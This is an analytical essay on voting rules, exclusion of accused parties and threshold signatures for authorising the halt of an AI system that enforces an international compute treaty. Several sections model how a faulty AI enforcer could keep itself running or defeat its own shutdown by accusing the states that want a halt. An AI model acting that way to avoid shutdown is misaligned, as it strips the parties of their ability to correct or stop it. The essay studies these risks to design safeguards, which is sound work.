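With unequal votes, a party's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose eight parties share 15 votes. Two great powers have four votes each, a middle power has two, and five small states have one each. If a halt needs ten votes, blocking it takes six. Each great power can block a halt with the help of the middle power or two small states, but not alone. If a halt needs 12 votes, blocking it takes only four, so each great power has a veto.

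A voting-power index is meant to express such differences as a number. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is based on every possible group of signatories. A party is critical to a group if the group has enough votes with that party and too few without it. A party's index is the number of groups to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all parties. The eight parties can form 256 groups, counting the empty one. With a threshold of ten, 70 of these have enough votes. Each great power is critical to 58 of them, the middle power to 18 and each small state to 12. The counts for all eight parties add up to 194, so each great power has an index of 58/194, or about 30 per cent.

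Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different measure in 1954. They imagined the parties signing one after another, in every possible order. A party's index is the share of these orders in which its signature completes the required total. The table compares the two measures.

| | Each great power | Middle power | Each small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of votes | 26.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
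| Banzhaf index, ten votes needed | 29.9% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Banzhaf index, 12 votes needed | 25.8% | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| Shapley–Shubik index, ten votes needed | 28.6% | 11.9% | 6.2% |
| Shapley–Shubik index, 12 votes needed | 35.7% | 9.5% | 3.8% |

Raising the threshold from ten to 12 increases the great powers' share of voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index, as one would expect of parties that have just acquired a veto, but on the Banzhaf index their share falls and the middle power's rises. With a threshold of 12, only 32 groups have enough votes. Both great powers are critical to all of them, but the middle power is critical to 20 of the 32, compared with 18 of 70 when the threshold was ten, so its share of the total rises.

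The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices can differ greatly. If every member of the Security Council either supports or opposes a draft, a permanent member has about 105 times the power of an elected one by the Shapley–Shubik index, but about ten times by the Banzhaf index.

For a halt rule, it is more useful to measure the power to stop something separately from the power to bring it about, as the sociologist James Coleman suggested in 1971. With a threshold of ten, a great power that withdrew would defeat 58 of the 70 successful groups, or 83 per cent. With a threshold of 12, it would defeat all of them. By joining, it could turn 58 of the 186 unsuccessful groups into successful ones under a threshold of ten, but only 32 of 224 under a threshold of 12. The higher threshold therefore makes it easier for a great power to block a halt by holding out, and harder for it to bring one about by signing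 in bad faith. A single index does not show both effects.

All these measures treat every group or every order as equally likely, but alliances make some far more likely than others. If the middle power always votes with one of the great powers, the pair has six votes and can block any halt, even with a threshold of ten. Negotiators would do better to list the coalitions they fear and add up the votes in each. The limits on the threshold then work as before, with a and b counted in votes. If a coalition with six votes might sign in bad faith and a great power might hold out, the threshold can be anywhere from seven to 11.

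### Would major states accept less than a veto?

The basic version of Aarne and Petrie's chip proposal gives every approver a veto over new rulesets. They also consider a voting system in which a ruleset needs k of n votes. Some states could have more votes than others, and even a multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on the power to block. Without it, the others could combine against one of them and, for instance, pass a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly in that state, perhaps over a political quarrel or to force a leading developer to share its technology. No known mechanism can guarantee that the rules will be neutral. A state that expects this will bargain for a veto or enough votes to block alone. Splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives would not help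 much, because its government would have reason to make them vote together.

Requiring every approver's signature also ensures that a new rule reflects real agreement about a danger. But a larger group is more likely to include a state that is relaxed about the danger, and the most relaxed approver decides whether a rule passes. A larger group also takes longer to agree, which is a problem when the technology changes quickly. A small group leaves out most states, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver.

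These arguments concern vetoes over new restrictions. Halting this kind of enforcer would mean signing a ruleset that lifts the restrictions, so a veto would keep them in place. The most cautious approver would then decide whether the enforcer halts. A major state that relies on the veto to block hostile rules could therefore remain bound by a faulty one because another approver refuses to sign.

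There is also a case for supermajorities, because a large majority that can overrule one state can stop it from using its veto to accumulate power. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept this if they were uncertain enough about which of them would be overruled. That is plausible for states of similar strength, but a state that already leads in AI can guess that the others would use their votes against it.

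Some technical features could make it easier for states to give up a veto. If there were a baseline ruleset to fall back on, a state that rejected a new ruleset could let its current one expire. Rulesets might also limit what later ones could contain, although a ban on favouring particular states is hard to express precisely enough for a chip to apply. A simpler limit is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. No state would then need a veto against new restrictions, but the parties could not tighten a rule that proved too weak.

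Aarne and Petrie write that a major state needs at least n − k votes to block a new ruleset. The correct figure is the blocking number, n − k + 1. In the example with 15 votes and a threshold of 11, their formula implies that a great power with four votes has a veto, but the other parties hold the remaining 11 votes and could pass the ruleset without it. A state that used the published formula to negotiate its share of votes might not discover the error until it was outvoted.

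Existing institutions mostly support the prediction that the strongest states will demand a veto. They demanded one at the UN in 1945, and the United States has kept its blocking share at the IMF. The European Union is a partial exception. Its largest members gave up their vetoes over most legislation, but all members kept them over foreign policy and taxation. The power to disable a country's data centres is much closer to foreign policy and taxation than to ordinary market rules.

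### Two draft treaties with different rules

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has produced draft agreements that answer this question differently. The table compares *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* with *Article III*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of the institute's leaders. In both drafts, an Executive Council oversees a technical body led by a Director-General.

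| | Two-state draft | Fifteen-member draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members |
| Ordinary decisions | Consensus | Majority, one vote each |
| Recalling the Director-General | Consensus | Two-thirds |
| Emergency changes to the limits | Lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves, with a veto for each member | Lapse after 30 days unless a majority of those voting approves |

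In the two-state draft, the United States and China can each also veto the technical body's decisions. Medium-sized training runs need written approval from inspectors representing both countries, so either side can block them. The reasons given for this structure are that no agreement could work without these two countries and that fewer parties can change the rules faster. However, the rules can change quickly only if the two countries agree.

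Neither draft hands enforcement to an AI system. If the two-state Council had to decide whether to halt such a system, no threshold would work as long as one member might sign a wrongful order and one might refuse a justified order. Consensus protects each country from a halt arranged by the other, but it also lets either country keep a faulty system running. The drafters expect the Council to expand, and under consensus every new member could also block a halt.

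The draft with a fifteen-member Council gives seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council but no veto. A majority of the draft's Council is eight, and a quorum is ten. If only ten members attend and the rule counts those present, six votes decide. For emergency changes, the draft counts only members "present and voting", so if five of those ten abstain, three votes are enough. A halt rule worded this way would be too easy for a violator to exploit, so it should require a fixed number of signatures or a fraction of the whole Council.

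Changing the voting rules is far harder. Under *Article XIV* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, one-third of all parties must support considering an amendment, and a single objection then defeats it. If the Council has recommended the change and no party rejects it within 90 days, all parties are considered to have consented. Barberà and Jackson proved that majority decisions are self-stable when combined with a voting rule that only unanimity can change. The draft would therefore protect its majority rule from a temporary coalition, but it would also leave the parties stuck with the quorum problem if they noticed it too late.

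The five permanent members would probably not all join on these terms. Each has held a veto in the Security Council since 1945, and would have to go without one on a technology that may matter more to it than most of the Council's business.

### When outvoted states obey

A voting rule works only if the outvoted members comply. In September 2015, European Union governments decided by qualified majority to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary then took none of the asylum seekers, and the Czech Republic took 12. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken the law, but by then the scheme had ended. This happened even though the EU has its own courts and a large shared budget, which most treaties lack.

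The economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006). In their model, no outside authority can make states comply, so a state that loses a vote obeys only if it values the future benefits of cooperation more than what it would gain by disobeying now.

Suppose, for example, that a treaty is worth 10 a year to a state, that the state values each year 10 per cent less than the one before, and that disobeying a decision would end the treaty. The years to come are then worth 90 to the state, so it will obey a decision that means a loss of 60, but not one that means a loss of 120.

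Raising the threshold does not solve this. If a decision needs 12 votes instead of eight, the other members outvote the state less often, but when they do, it still loses 120 by obeying. The treaty may also be worth less each year because useful decisions fail. If eight was the most beneficial threshold and states would not obey decisions made under it, they would not obey decisions made under 12 either. In the basic model, therefore, the best rule is either the threshold that would be ideal if everyone obeyed or unanimity, under which nobody is outvoted. This helps to explain why so many international organisations require unanimity even though it blocks many useful decisions.

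Unanimity prevents disobedience in the model because a failed proposal leaves every state free to carry on as before. A failed vote to halt the enforcer leaves State A under sanction, so unanimity would not have the same effect there. If renewal required unanimity, State A could stop the enforcer by refusing to sign, but a violator could do the same.

A treaty enforcer also changes the model's central assumption, that states cannot be compelled to obey. If the chips in State A's data centre are locked, State A cannot choose whether to comply. Majority rule might then work among states that would never obey a majority voluntarily. But these states must first decide whether to install the enforcer, and it cannot compel them before it is installed. A state that expects a loss of 120 from one decision, under a treaty worth 90 to it, has reason to stay out or to demand a veto before it joins.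 If it joins anyway, it has a continuing incentive to build chips without the locks.

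## Barring the accused party from the vote

Courts follow the maxim that nobody should judge their own case. A treaty could apply it by barring a party from voting on a halt if the enforcer has accused that party, since the accused would vote to halt the enforcer whether or not it had broken the treaty.

The maxim that no one should judge their own case assumes that other judges have no stake in it. But if State A is accused, its ally wants the sanction lifted and its rival profits while it lasts, so barring State A alone still leaves interested parties in the vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both the accuser and the accused from votes on challenge inspections, but when an AI system makes the accusation, there is no accusing state to exclude.

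### What exclusion does to the arithmetic

In the running example of 15 parties, five bad-faith signers and four holdouts, the halt threshold can be anything from 6 to 11. If the treaty bars the violator, who is one of the five, 14 parties can still vote, including the violator's four allies, and the threshold can be anything from 5 to 10. The number of workable thresholds is still six, because it equals n − a − b and barring the violator reduces both n and a by one.

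Excluding the accused party therefore cannot create a workable threshold where a treaty had none. In the dispute among five states, State A had two allies if it was guilty and faced three reluctant states if it was innocent. Without State A, there are four voters, with two possible bad-faith signers and three possible holdouts, and still no threshold works.

Under a plain count of signatures, barring the accused party has the same effect as raising the threshold by one. That party would always sign, so requiring 10 signatures from the other 14 parties is equivalent to requiring 11 from among all 15.

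Barring a reliable party other than the accused removes one workable threshold. Barring a party like State B, which would sign wrongly on one occasion and refuse wrongly on another, adds one, but someone would have to identify State B as unreliable before it voted.

Excluding the accused party matters much more when a single refusal can decide the outcome. If a sanction needs unanimous approval, for example, the accused state could block it. The UN Charter and the EU treaties both have exclusion rules for decisions that one state could otherwise block.

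### Obligatory abstention at the UN

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes (text quoted in Opinio Juris, *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter*, 2008). The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and the use of force, so a permanent member can still veto sanctions against itself.

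Council members have seldom obeyed even this limited rule. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) found that only six had ever abstained because of it. Britain and France did so in 1946 in a dispute with Lebanon and Syria, though neither conceded that a dispute existed. Britain abstained again in two cases in 1947, and Egypt abstained once in 1950. India and Pakistan abstained on resolutions about their own conflict between 1950 and 1953, the only case in which both sides followed the rule consistently. The last abstention was Argentina's, on 23 June 1960, in a vote about the capture of Adolf Eichmann on its territory.

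In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Ukraine under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, and the Security Council did not discuss whether Russia should have abstained. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* describes the duty to abstain as obligatory in theory but voluntary in practice.

The wording makes the rule easy to avoid. A member can deny that there is a dispute, that it is a party to one, or that the decision falls under Chapter VI. In the early cases the Council tended to avoid ruling on these questions, and no outside body decides them for it. Permanent members also have little reason to insist on the rule, since a precedent against one of them could later apply to the others.

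Members have also debated whether a state that gives a party substantial diplomatic, political and military support should abstain too. That would exclude allies from the vote, but in a treaty among rival blocs it could disqualify most of the voters.

### Poland and Hungary

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the EU to suspend some of a member's rights, including its vote, for a serious and persistent breach of the Union's values. Under the procedure described by ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, the leaders of all the other member states must first agree that there is a breach. Ministers can then suspend the accused state's rights with the support of 72 per cent of the other states, representing 65 per cent of the other states' combined population. The accused state has no vote at either step.

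With 27 members, the first step needs 26 governments and the second needs 19. The accused state loses its veto, but a single ally can still block the first step. *Hungary's Orban backs Poland against Brussels* (DW, 2016) reported that Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, offered Poland this protection on 8 January 2016. In October 2016, a post on Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, argued that Poland was ignoring the European Commission's demands because it knew sanctions could never pass.

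The Commission started proceedings against Poland anyway in December 2017. Within days Orbán called them pointless because Hungary would block them, according to DW's *Hungary will block punitive action on Poland* (2017). When the European Parliament started proceedings against Hungary in September 2018, Poland promised the same day to oppose any sanctions. Hungary's foreign minister later said that the two governments had assured each other of support, according to the Hungarian government's *Hungary will not vote through any sanctions against Poland*. Each state was barred from voting on its own case but could still vote on the other's.

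Parliament's vote against Hungary also shows that a result can depend on whether abstentions count. The vote needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and it passed by 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions. The 448 were 69 per cent of those who voted for or against, but with abstentions counted they would have been 65 per cent, and the vote would have failed. Hungary challenged the result, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) held that Parliament had been right to leave the abstentions out.

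Neither case reached sanctions. The Commission closed Poland's in May 2024, after a new government had taken office. Hungary's was still open on 24 November 2026, although Péter Magyar had defeated Orbán in April and his party had changed more than a hundred laws, as tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reports. Parliament was expected to vote in December on ending the case. This would again require a two-thirds majority, which LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026) puts at 480 of Parliament's 719 members, or fewer if some abstained. The centre-right wanted to close the case, while much of the centre and left thought it too early. European Pravda's *В Еврокомиссии напомнили, что не могут сами прекратить процедуру против Венгрии* (2026) explains that the Commission cannot close the case because Parliament started it. Parliament can end it, or the member states can conclude their own discussions.

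The promises between Poland and Hungary probably discouraged the other governments from trying to impose sanctions, but no vote ever tested those promises. They also can't be the whole explanation, because the other states still did not bring Hungary's case to a sanctions vote after Poland's new government, which had no such pact with Orbán, took office in December 2023. The other states had held nine formal hearings by November 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure* (2025). They may have expected another government to protect Hungary, or been reluctant to take away a fellow member's vote.

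One remedy would be to lower the threshold. The European Parliament has proposed a reform of Article 7, which Jankovsky discusses, but changing the EU treaties requires the consent of every member, including any that expects to be accused.

Another remedy would be to bar every accused state from every such vote. Hungary could then not have protected Poland once both were under proceedings. But this would give more power to whoever makes the accusations, which for a treaty enforced by an AI system is the system whose shutdown the parties are voting on.

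### An enforcer that chooses its judges

Suppose that halting the enforcer requires two-thirds of the 15 parties, or ten votes, and ten parties want to halt it. Before they sign, the enforcer accuses three of the ten of breaking the treaty, which bars accused parties from the vote. Seven supporters remain among 12 voters, one short of the eight needed for two-thirds, so the halt fails.

A single accusation would have been enough, because it would have left nine supporters among 14 voters, one short of the ten needed. The table shows how many supporters of a halt the enforcer would have to accuse to defeat the halt. In the second column, a halt needs two-thirds of the parties still allowed to vote. In the third, it needs ten signatures however many parties are barred.

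| Parties that want a halt | Accusations needed under a two-thirds rule | Accusations needed if ten signatures are always required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 13 | 10 | 4 |

This could happen without the enforcer planning it. If a software error caused it to sanction three states wrongly, those states would have the most direct experience of the fault and a reason to want a halt, but the exclusion rule would stop them from signing for one.

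Accusations could also help to pass a wrongful halt. An intruder who wanted to end enforcement could make the enforcer accuse parties that opposed a halt. Eight signatures are too few among 15 voters, but they are enough if the treaty bars three opponents. A faulty enforcer could keep itself running in a similar way under a rule that requires two-thirds of the parties to renew it. If six of the 15 refuse, it stops. If it accuses two of those six, the nine that support renewal are enough.

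Requiring a fixed number of signatures prevents both of these, since barring an opponent no longer lowers the requirement. But a fixed number also makes a justified halt easier to defeat by accusing its supporters, as the table shows.

### Limiting who can be barred

The treaty could let a separate body, such as a panel of judges, decide whether an accusation is strong enough to bar a party from voting. This would stop the enforcer from directly choosing who votes, but the panel would need time and might depend on the enforcer's own records for evidence. If accused parties kept their votes until the panel ruled, the bar would have no effect in an urgent dispute. If they lost their votes immediately, a false accusation would still keep a party from voting until the ruling. The parties would also have to appoint the panel's members, and the World Trade Organization's experience suggests that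 one state could leave the panel empty if appointments required consensus.

Even a good panel could let the enforcer block a halt by making many false accusations. Suppose the panel wrongly upholds one false accusation in ten, with each mistake independent of the others. If exactly ten parties want a halt and the enforcer falsely accuses all of them, there is a 65 per cent chance that the panel bars at least one, which is enough to defeat the halt. With 11 supporters, the panel would have to bar at least four, which has only about a 2 per cent chance of happening. The number of supporters beyond the minimum can therefore matter more than the quality of the panel.

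Another approach is to bar only parties whose breaches were established before the dispute began. EU law has a similar rule for budgets. Verfassungsblog's *With or Without Hungary* notes that a state in breach of budgetary discipline loses its vote when the other governments decide on measures under the same treaty article. For a treaty enforcer, a cut-off date would stop a last-minute accusation from changing the result. But if this were State A's first offence, it would keep its vote in its own case, while a state that broke the treaty years ago would lose its vote in an unrelated dispute. A fault that goes unnoticed for a year could also produce a series of false findings that predate the dispute.

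The treaty would then need a way to restore lost votes. Hungary never lost its vote, but the case against it stayed open for months after the government that had caused it left office. A treaty could restore votes automatically after, say, two years unless a panel finds a new breach. Until then, a barred state would still have to obey the treaty, and the AI system could sanction it even though the state had no vote on shutting the system down.

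A cap on exclusions would limit the damage from false accusations. Under the two-thirds rule with a cap of three, 10 signatures halt the enforcer if nobody is barred. If the enforcer uses all three exclusions on supporters of a halt, the halt needs 11 supporters before the exclusions. If an intruder uses all three on opponents, the halt needs only 8. All these numbers are within the workable range of 6 to 11, so the treaty would still work even if the exclusions were misused as much as the cap allows. With a cap of four it might not, because a justified halt could need 12 supporters and four holdouts would leave only 11.

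A cap on the number of barred parties also protects real violators once it is reached. With a cap of three, if five states broke the treaty together, two would still vote. A faulty enforcer could use all three places to bar its critics, and a violator could keep its vote by arranging for minor allies to commit small breaches first and fill those places.

The last option is to let everyone vote and set the threshold high enough to offset the votes of the accused. Requiring 11 of 15 signatures gives the same result as a two-thirds rule that bars one, two or three accused parties, if all of them support a halt. For example, if three accused parties sign, eight of the other 12 must also sign, just as they would if the three were barred. But with the higher threshold, the enforcer gains nothing from accusing anyone, and nobody has to decide which accusations are serious enough to take away a state's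 vote.

A threshold of 11 makes some justified halts harder. If the fault is that the enforcer overlooks violations, it has wrongly accused nobody, so all 11 signatures must come from parties that noticed the problem themselves. If four parties did not sign, all the others would have to. But a threshold of nine or ten would also guard against the violator without barring it from the vote, because the estimate of five bad-faith signers already includes it.

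This option lets State A vote on whether to lift its own sanction, which other governments may find hard to defend at home. Barring State A from the vote would still be necessary if the treaty gave it a veto over renewals, because it could use that veto to end enforcement against itself however many signatures were required.

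## How shared keys turn a vote into a shutdown order

A halt threshold of 11 out of 15 works only if the enforcer can check that 11 parties approved. A violator could send a message in their names, so the enforcer cannot rely on the names alone. The chips that Aarne and Petrie describe would check digital signatures instead.

To use digital signatures, a party generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It calculates a signature from the private key and the text of an order. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Forging a signature without the private key would take an impractical amount of computing. The enforcer stores only public keys, so a thief who copied its memory could not sign anything.

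The simplest way for the enforcer to check a halt order is to store 15 public keys, one for each party, and count the valid signatures. Alternatively, the parties can share one private key, divided into key shares so that any 11 parties can sign with it, but no fewer. The enforcer then stores one public key and checks one signature, called a threshold signature.

### Splitting a secret among five states

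*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret into shares so that a set number of them recover it and one fewer reveal nothing. When that number is three, the secret can be s, the value at x = 0 of a curve of the form f(x) = s + ax + bx², and each share is a point on the curve. Any three shares determine the curve and therefore s, but two are not enough.

Suppose that five states want any three of them to be able to recover the secret 7. Someone picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and writes

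f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x²

All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. State B's share is the value at x = 2, which is 7 + 6 + 20 = 33, or 16 modulo 17. The shares of States A to E are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11.

States A, B and C can recover the secret by multiplying their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results:

3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 1 × 10 = 7

The multipliers depend only on which states take part. For States B, D and E they are 9, 12 and 14, and the total is 466, which is also 7 modulo 17.

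If only States A and B compare shares, they know that the secret is 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 plus State C's share, which equals State C's share minus 3. That share could be any of the 17 possible numbers, and each would give a different secret. For example, if it is 10, the secret is 7. The two numbers in the formula were chosen at random, so the shares that States A and B hold fit every possible secret equally well. Real keys use a much larger modulus, typically a prime with more than 70 digits.

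Shamir pointed out that such a scheme can survive the loss of half the shares and the theft of all but one of the rest. With 15 shares and a threshold of 8, if seven parties lost their shares and thieves copied seven of the remaining eight, the eight parties who still had shares could recover the secret and the thieves could not. This matches the earlier case of seven bad-faith signers and seven holdouts, where 8 was the only workable threshold.

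Destroying shares can also stop a system. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, an informal forum proposal, describes encrypting an AI so that it can run only while enough custodians keep their shares. If running it took ten of 15 shares, any six custodians could stop it by destroying theirs. Six parties can likewise block a renewal that needs ten signatures, but nobody could reverse the destruction of shares.

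### Signing without rebuilding the key

If States A, B and C combined their shares on one computer to sign a halt order, that computer would hold the whole private key. Whoever controlled it could copy the key and sign later orders alone, so using the key once could lower the threshold from three to one.

A threshold signature avoids this because each state calculates with its own share and sends only the result. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method. The Internet Research Task Force published it for information, not as an official internet standard.

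FROST builds on an ordinary signature scheme named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. The scheme uses a mathematical group with a fixed public element B. Multiplying B by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is infeasible for today's computers. If the private key is s, the public key is P = sB. The signer picks a random number r, called a nonce, and calculates R = rB. A hash function, which scrambles any text into a number, then turns R, P and the order into a number c. The signature consists of R and

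z = r + cs

Anyone can check it by testing whether zB = R + cP. The two sides match because both equal (r + cs)B.

The multipliers from the previous example let three states calculate z together. Suppose c is 4. Each state multiplies its share by its multiplier and by c, then adds its own nonce.

| Modulo 17 | State A | State B | State C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 15 | 16 | 10 | |
| Multiplier | 3 | −3 | 1 | |
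| Share × multiplier × 4 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Nonce | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Number the state sends | 12 | 0 | 15 | 10 |

A single signer with the private key 7 and the nonce 16 would calculate 16 + 4 × 7 = 44, which is also 10 modulo 17. The enforcer cannot tell whether one signer or a group of states produced the signature, and no state has seen the private key. Without the nonces, anyone could work out each state's share from the number it sent.

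### The two rounds of FROST

FROST adds a second nonce for each signer to block forgery attacks that worked against earlier schemes of this kind. A coordinator passes messages between the signers. In the first round, each signer generates its two nonces and sends the coordinator the corresponding multiples of B, which commit the signer to the nonces without revealing them.

In the second round, the coordinator sends every signer the order and the full list of commitments. Each signer checks the order and confirms that its commitments are on the list. It then calculates its response, partly by multiplying its second nonce by a number derived from the order and the list. This ties the response to one text and one group of signers. The signer deletes its nonces, and the coordinator adds up the responses and checks the total against the group's public key.

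Using a nonce twice can reveal a share. In the simplified example, suppose State A reuses the nonce 2 on an order for which c is 5. It sends 2 + 5 × 3 × 15, which is 6 modulo 17. An observer who saw it send 12 the first time can subtract 12 from 6 to get 11 modulo 17, which equals three times State A's share. Solving for the share gives 15. A faulty random number generator could therefore let an observer steal State A's share.

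The security analysis assumes that an attacker controls fewer signers than the threshold, which is the condition q ≥ a + 1 from the earlier arithmetic. It also allows for a corrupt coordinator, since the coordinator never learns a secret. But a corrupt coordinator can refuse to pass on messages, so the treaty should not let the enforcer be the coordinator. Connolly and colleagues also describe a version in which the signers send everything directly to one another.

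A signer can obstruct a halt more effectively by pretending to cooperate than by openly refusing. Suppose the threshold is 11 and four of the 15 parties secretly want to keep a faulty enforcer running. If the coordinator picks one of them as a signer, that party can spoil the signature by sending a wrong number. The coordinator can find out who sent it and try again with someone else. In the worst case, the four each spoil one attempt and the fifth succeeds.

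Parties that never reply cause a different problem, because a coordinator using FROST cannot tell a refusal from a broken connection. If the coordinator waited six hours before replacing each silent party, four such parties could delay the halt by a day. An additional protocol called ROAST lets honest signers finish even when others don't reply, and a treaty that used FROST for emergencies would need something like it.

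### Creating a key that nobody has seen

In the example of five states, someone had to act as the dealer, who chooses the secret 7 and hands out the shares. Connolly and colleagues describe how a dealer could work, but everyone must trust the dealer to choose numbers at random, keep them confidential and delete them afterwards. Rival states would struggle to agree on a dealer.

The five states could instead generate the key jointly. Each state picks its own random formula of the same form and sends every other state one value from it. Suppose the five formulas start with the secret numbers 3, 5, 1, 6 and 9. These add up to 24, which is 7 modulo 17, so the group's private key is 7, although nobody calculates it. State A's own formula gives 6 at x = 1, and the other states send it 10, 9, 14 and 10. The five values add up to 49, or 15 modulo 17, which is State A's share. To produce the public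 key, each state publishes its starting number multiplied by B, and anyone can add the results.

A dishonest state might send values that do not come from a single formula, and the group's shares could then fail when it needs them. To prevent this, each state also publishes the other numbers in its formula multiplied by B. If State D's formula is 6 + 5x + 3x², it publishes 6B, 5B and 3B. State A, which received 14 from State D, can then check that 14B equals 6B + 5B + 3B. Nobody can recover the 6, 5 and 3 from the published values. The parties should also sign a test order before the treaty takes effect, when a failure would do no harm.

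### Replacing shares before a thief has enough

If a treaty sets a threshold of 11 shares, a thief who steals one a year will have the whole key after 11 years. To prevent this, *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed that the holders periodically renew their shares without changing the secret.

To do so, the five states jointly generate a random formula whose value at x = 0 is zero, such as x + 2x², and add its values to their shares. The shares change from 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11 to 1, 9, 14, 16 and 15. States A, B and C still recover the same secret, because 3 × 1 − 3 × 9 + 14 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17. But a thief who combined the old shares of States A and B with the new share of State C would get 11 instead of 7. The public key stays the same, so the enforcer needs no update.

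*Practical Share Renewal for Large Amounts of Data* (Subbiah and Blough, 2005) explains that when shares are renewed periodically, an attacker learns nothing unless it obtains a full threshold of shares within one period. With yearly renewal, the attacker would have to steal 11 shares in the same year.

The renewal procedure can also be attacked. *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) shows that an intruder who moves from one party to another can defeat both this method and one in which the parties divide each old share into new pieces. A treaty should therefore specify a particular protocol with a published security proof. Every party must also delete its old share, but no party can prove to the others that it has done so. If 11 parties kept their old shares from the same period, they could still use them to produce valid signatures.

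### The state of the standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is gathering designs for threshold signatures and related tools. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) set out the requirements in January 2026. Submissions need open-source code, performance tests and a proof of security against participants who break the protocol. NIST aims to build a public body of reference material that could inform later recommendations, but it has not promised a standard.

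Research teams presented 60 preliminary proposals in three rounds, the last of which ended on 13 October 2026. They include FROST and several methods for joint key generation. Complete submissions were originally due by 19 October, but as of 20 November NIST had still not confirmed the deadlines. It had planned a first report on the proposals for about 2027.

A treaty meant to last for decades also has to plan for quantum computers. FROST depends on the group's private key, s, being hard to calculate from its public key, P. Someone with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do that calculation and sign a halt order without stealing any shares. In a NIST presentation, Regenscheid (2026) gave the agency's proposed timetable, which would deprecate the vulnerable signature methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, when a chip built in 2028 might still be running.

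NIST has already standardised signatures designed to resist quantum computers, including ML-DSA, but each is made by a single signer. At least three of the 60 proposals would produce ML-DSA signatures by threshold methods, but they have yet to go through NIST's public analysis. In the meantime, an enforcer could require both a FROST signature and quantum-resistant ones, so that an attacker would have to break both methods. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST's planned ban would still allow such combinations.

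### Why separate signatures may suit a treaty better

Fifteen parties could avoid most of this machinery if each signed with its own key. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, the manufacturer would put the approving states' public keys into each chip during assembly. The chip would check each signature and apply the treaty's rule.

| | One threshold signature | Separate signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys in the enforcer | One | One for each party |
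| How parties sign | Together, in two rounds | Alone, at any time |
| Effect of an invalid contribution | Spoils the attempt | The enforcer ignores it |
| Who signed | Hidden from the enforcer | Visible to everyone |
| Changing a party's weight | New shares and often a new key | A new entry in a table |
| Adding a party | New shares, same public key | A new public key in every enforcer |

Threshold signatures save space, but the saving hardly matters with so few signers. One version of FROST produces a 64-byte signature however many parties sign. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, according to Regenscheid, so 11 separate signatures take about 27 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Separate signatures can also be quantum-resistant now, without waiting for quantum-resistant threshold signatures.

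If signatures are named and a thief signs a halt order with State B's key, State B will see its name on the order and can object. With a threshold signature, the theft might go unnoticed. Named signatures also let the parties learn from past votes which states tend to support violators. But a small state may be afraid to sign openly against a powerful neighbour that profits from a fault. FROST would give such a state only limited protection, because the coordinator knows who took part.

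The best argument for a single group key is that some enforcers may be hard to update. If the treaty covers millions of chips and some stay offline for months, a list of 15 public keys will be out of date on many of them whenever a party changes its key. With a group key, the parties can renew their shares or admit a member without updating the chips.

The two methods also work together. Each state could split its own private key among its foreign ministry, defence ministry and head of government, so that any two of them can sign. The enforcer would still receive one named signature per state, and a thief who broke into one ministry could not sign for the state.

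### Writing "two-thirds, including both blocs" into software

A treaty might require a halt order to have the support of two-thirds of the parties, "including both blocs". Diplomats may like the phrase because it leaves open how much support from each bloc is enough, but a machine needs a number. The earlier double-majority rule, with groups of six and nine, required a majority of each. To apply it to separate signatures, the enforcer would make three checks:

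- at least ten valid signatures from different parties
- at least four of them from the bloc of six
- at least five of them from the bloc of nine

Ten signatures, three from the smaller bloc and seven from the larger, would fail the second check. The enforcer has to count different parties rather than signatures, or State A could sign ten times. If votes are weighted, it would look up each signer's weight in a table and add them up. If the treaty bars an accused party from voting, the enforcer can ignore that party's signature, but someone would have to tell it which party that is.

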